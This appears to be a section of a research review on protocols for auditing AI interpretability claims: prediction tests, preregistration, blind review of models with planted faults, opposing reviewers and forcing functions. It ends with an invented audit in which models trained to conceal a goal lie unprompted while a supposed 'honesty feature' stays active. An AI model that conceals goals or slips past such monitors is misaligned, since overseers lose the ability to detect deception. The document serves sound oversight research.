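The most direct way for a reviewer to test an interpretation is to write down what it implies for inputs nobody has looked at, then run the model on them. This applies counterfactual simulatability to a person's interpretation. For example, a reviewer who thinks the husky classifier relies on the dog should predict that its answer will stay the same when someone replaces the lawn with sand.

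The test works against every source of over-reading, because a wrong interpretation usually leads to wrong predictions no matter why the reviewer believed it. It also doesn't require agreement about what an explanation means. A reviewer who guesses on 20 yes/no predictions, each with an even chance of being right, will get 15 or more right only 2.1% of the time.

That calculation assumes that guessing gets half of them right. If 16 of the 20 changes have no effect, somebody who always predicts "no effect" scores 80% without understanding anything. People can also predict many effects from common sense. A fair test therefore includes about as many changes that matter as changes that don't, and compares the reviewer with others who make the same predictions without the explanation. Without such a comparison, the AI agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested would have seemed to benefit from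 their tools.

The new inputs must also differ from the ones that suggested the interpretation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing on altered inputs and on data from other sources, choosing cases at random and reporting failures. People who interpret a unit from the examples that activate it most would often fail this test, as they did when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs.

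Preregistration extends the idea from predictions to the whole analysis. Before looking at the test data, the team records what it will measure, on which cases, and what result would count against its claim. This prevents a mistake described by Buja and colleagues, in which an analyst notices two clusters in a graph and then statistically tests the same data to confirm that they differ. The test is bound to succeed, because the analyst chose the clusters for looking different.

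An AI auditor has many opportunities to make this mistake. An auditor who checks many features for a link with deception risks false alarms from repeated tests, as in the salmon study, and needs a list of the planned tests to correct for them. Lan and colleagues note that measuring an effect on a model's raw scores instead of its probabilities can change which components seem most important. A team that chooses between these measures after seeing both results can pick the one it prefers without feeling dishonest.

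Setting a threshold in advance also guards against wishful thinking when a team would prefer to find nothing. It makes disagreement easier, because colleagues can object to the number before anyone knows who will dislike the result.

The argument for preregistering audits rests on this reasoning and on experience in other sciences, not on trials with AI overseers. A strict plan can also make people ignore surprises, and a dangerous model may do something the plan doesn't cover. Buja and colleagues call this "missed discovery" and value graphs because they can reveal things nobody planned to test for. A sensible compromise is to explore freely on one set of cases, then register the most important findings and test them on a second set. Lan and colleagues, who want the field to develop shared audit guidelines, also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

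### Blind review of models with planted faults

Predictions test an interpretation of one model, but testing whether reviewers can tell safe models from unsafe ones requires both kinds. A separate team prepares some models with a hidden fault and some without, then gives them all the same harmless extra training so that they look alike in other respects. Reviewers examine the explanations without knowing which models have a fault or how many do. Their hit and false-alarm rates are then used to calculate their d′ (sensitivity) and c (criterion).

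The test needs both models with a fault and models without one, because it can't measure false alarms if every model has a fault. Perception researchers also routinely mix in cases with known answers. Li and colleagues included two lineups with an obvious answer in each participant's set, and used them to exclude 11 of 454 participants who were clearly not trying. They also had people judge 36 lineups made up only of null graphs.

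*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows what planted errors can reveal. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built trust, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

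| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these radiologists had been tested only with correct suggestions, all three groups would have seemed about equally good. The planted errors showed how much they depended on the AI. The experiment did not test whether learning this made them more careful, so it supports planting errors to measure overreliance but not to reduce it. The figures also concern an AI's suggestions about a patient, which differ from explanations of the AI itself.

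Preparing enough models takes a lot of work. Reviewers who find all of 10 planted faults could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be missing up to 26% of such faults. That limit falls to about 10% if they find 30 out of 30, and reaching 1% takes a perfect score on about 300 models. To save work, a team can reuse its models with new reviewers, but only while the answers stay secret.

Results from blind reviews may not carry over to real ones. Half of the models in a blind review might have a fault, while real faults are probably much rarer. People who expect few faults say "safe" more readily, so the measured sensitivity (d′) is more likely to hold in practice than the response bias (c). As in auditing games, planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. If so, poor results are a stronger reason to distrust explanations than good results are to trust them.

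### Arguing the opposite case

A team can also assign one reviewer to argue that the favored interpretation is wrong. The reviewer gets the same evidence, writes the best alternative explanation, and names a result that would be likely under the alternative and unlikely under the original. This counters the team's expectations and hopes by giving one person a reason to look for evidence against them. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did something similar when they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

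The closest experimental evidence is about advice from an AI assistant. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made decisions with an assistant's help and sometimes also saw a counter-explanation, which gave reasons against the assistant's recommendation. Showing counter-explanations only when people's trust was high reduced their over-reliance at those times by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of their final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations. *Adjust for Trust* suggests that people may look less closely at counterarguments that always appear.

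If the same is true of review teams, their members would soon stop paying attention to a permanent devil's advocate. It might be better to ask for the opposing case when everybody already agrees, and to assign it to a different person each time. None of this has been tested directly on teams that review AI models, and a counter-explanation on a screen is weaker opposition than a colleague who keeps asking questions.

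An opposing reviewer can over-read too, so the team should judge the reviewer's alternative by the test the reviewer proposes, not by how alarming it sounds. The role takes one person's time, or less if an AI writes the first draft. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers lists AI self-critiques among the methods that have reduced over-reliance on generative AI.

### Committing before seeing the AI's answer

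An AI's label for a feature or summary of a finding can determine what a reviewer sees in it. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prevent this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and think. One kind has people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

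An experiment published in 2021 tested this with pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them, and the researchers counted these three designs as forcing functions. The analysis covered 199 people. The table shows how well they found the ingredient to replace.

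| Help from the AI | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| With a forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still followed nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions and did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The forcing functions didn't significantly change performance across all questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

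When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. These designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The share who followed a wrong suggestion fell from 77% to 57% in this group and from 50% to 37% among the others, a drop that was not statistically significant.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, reports a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three different forcing prompts failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, especially among people with a low need for cognition. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking may be the harder problem, since a prompt to think again is little help to a reviewer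 who cannot find out whether the label is right.

A reviewer could commit to an interpretation of a feature by writing a label from the examples before seeing the AI's label. This takes a few minutes per feature, so it is practical for the handful of features that a safety argument relies on, but not for the tens of thousands in a whole autoencoder. A difference between the two labels is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the reviewer and the AI may have looked at the same misleading examples.

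### Warnings and training

The evidence that warning reviewers about over-reading works is poor, though it would take much less effort than other protocols. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, some participants were warned about possible false cues before they rated classifiers. When the explanations were saliency maps, the warning did not change the median rating of either the sound or the faulty classifier. When the explanations were based on concepts such as stripes, it lowered both medians by one point. A warning may therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good classifiers from bad ones, although medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure.

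The results from people who guessed the purpose of the walking-figure experiment are only weak evidence that awareness helps. False alarms fell when Lhotka and colleagues left out the claim about half the images, so removing a misleading cue may well do more than warning people about it.

Practice with lineups seems to make people faster but not more accurate, according to three experiments that Majumder and colleagues analyzed. Ability varied a good deal between people, but age, education and other background made little difference. Each person judged only ten lineups, so a longer course with feedback might improve accuracy. Buja and colleagues hope that looking at many null graphs will teach analysts which patterns they tend to imagine, and the same approach seems worth trying with AI explanations.

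Professional experience helps only somewhat, since even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Training is a reasonable addition to the other protocols, but it shouldn't replace hiding information from reviewers or testing their conclusions.

### Auditing an "honesty feature"

The following invented audit shows how the protocols fit together. A developer has trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a new model, and an automatic labeler has named one of the features "honesty". The feature was active in nearly all the model's answers during safety tests. The developer wants to use this as evidence that the answers were honest.

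An independent auditor plans the steps in the table. If any step fails, the audit ends and the developer may not use the feature as evidence of safety. A failure means that the claim about the feature is not supported well enough for that use, though the feature may still be related to honesty.

| Step | Result that would end the audit | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | No observation could count against it | The claim is testable |
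| Hear the opposing case | No planned test could separate a plausible rival from the claim | Three rivals, all testable |
| Lineup | Fewer than two of five reviewers pick the feature | Four pick it |
| New answers | The feature is active in more than 20% of lies or fewer than 80% of honest answers | 15% of lies, 90% of honest answers |
| Intervention | Raising the feature reduces lying no more than raising random features does | Lies fall from 80% to 45%; with random features they stay between 74% and 83% |
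| Planted faults | Reviewers flag fewer than nine of ten deceptive models, or more than two of ten sound ones | They flag four deceptive models and one sound one |

"This is an honesty feature" is too vague to test, so the auditor asks what the developer means by it. They agree it means that the feature is active when the model says what it takes to be true, is inactive when the model lies, and influences which of the two the model does. To find out what the model takes to be true, the auditor will ask it the same question in a separate conversation where it has no reason to lie. A false answer counts as honest if the model gives the same answer there.

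A colleague then argues against the feature's label. The feature might respond to words about honesty, such as "frankly", or to a confident tone. Or it might become inactive when the prompt tells the model to lie, in which case it would reveal nothing about a model that lies on its own initiative. Any of these would produce the examples on which the label was based. The last possibility is the most serious because it would make the feature useless for the developer's purpose, and the developer can test for it only with the models that have planted faults.

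The auditor records the pass marks in the table before anyone sees the test data. If anyone on the team has already seen the data, the auditor has to collect new data before continuing.

Before the lineup, two reviewers who don't know the label describe the feature from examples across its whole range of activity. One writes "sincere statements" and the other writes "speaking plainly". These descriptions are similar enough to proceed to the lineup, though the second fits the rival explanation about tone.

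Five other reviewers then each see 20 sets of texts, each showing what makes one feature active and what leaves it inactive. Each reviewer picks the set that best separates honest statements from lies. The other 19 sets are nulls, taken from features of the same model that are active about as often. Features from a random network would make the test too easy because they mostly respond to single words. Every reviewer gets different texts and different null features. Four of the five pick the right set, so the feature is related to honesty or to something that usually accompanies it.

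The next step uses 100 new honest answers and 100 new lies that the model was prompted to tell. Half of the lies include phrases like "to be honest", half of the honest answers sound hesitant, and some of the texts are in Serbian. The feature is active in 90% of the honest answers and 15% of the lies, a d′ of about 2.3. It performs about equally well in each of these groups, which rules out the rival explanations based on wording and tone. Lan and colleagues warn that an SAE feature can miss some cases of its concept because another feature has absorbed them. The auditor therefore also reads the honest answers in which the feature was inactive, and finds no pattern in them.

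The auditor then raises the feature's activity directly and tests the model on 100 prompts that ask for a lie. The model lies 45 times, compared with 80 normally, and its answers still make sense. The auditor also raises each of 20 random features by the same amount, and none of them reduces the number of lies below 74. The feature therefore influences whether the model lies, at least on these prompts.

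The results would look good at this point, and many teams would stop here. Suppose that 5% of models like this one are deceptive, and that the feature's activity would look reassuring in 15% of deceptive models and 90% of honest ones, the same shares as for single answers. Reassuring activity would then lower the estimated probability that the model is deceptive from 5% to 0.9%, and a developer with a limit of 1% would release it.

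For the last step, a separate team trains ten versions of the model to conceal a goal without any prompt telling them to, and ten others on harmless material. Reviewers who see only the feature's activity flag four of the ten deceptive models and one of the other ten. In the remaining six deceptive models, the feature stays active while they lie. With only ten deceptive models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Even 74% is well below the 90% that the auditor required, so the colleague who argued the opposite case was largely right.

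The audit rejects the claim. The feature responds to lies that a prompt asks for, but it often misses lies that the model tells without being asked. If its activity looks reassuring in 60% of deceptive models and 90% of sound ones, reassuring activity lowers a 5% risk of deception only to 3.4%, so the developer may not cite it as evidence that the model is honest. Low activity would raise the risk to about 17%, so the auditor recommends still treating it as a reason to investigate further.
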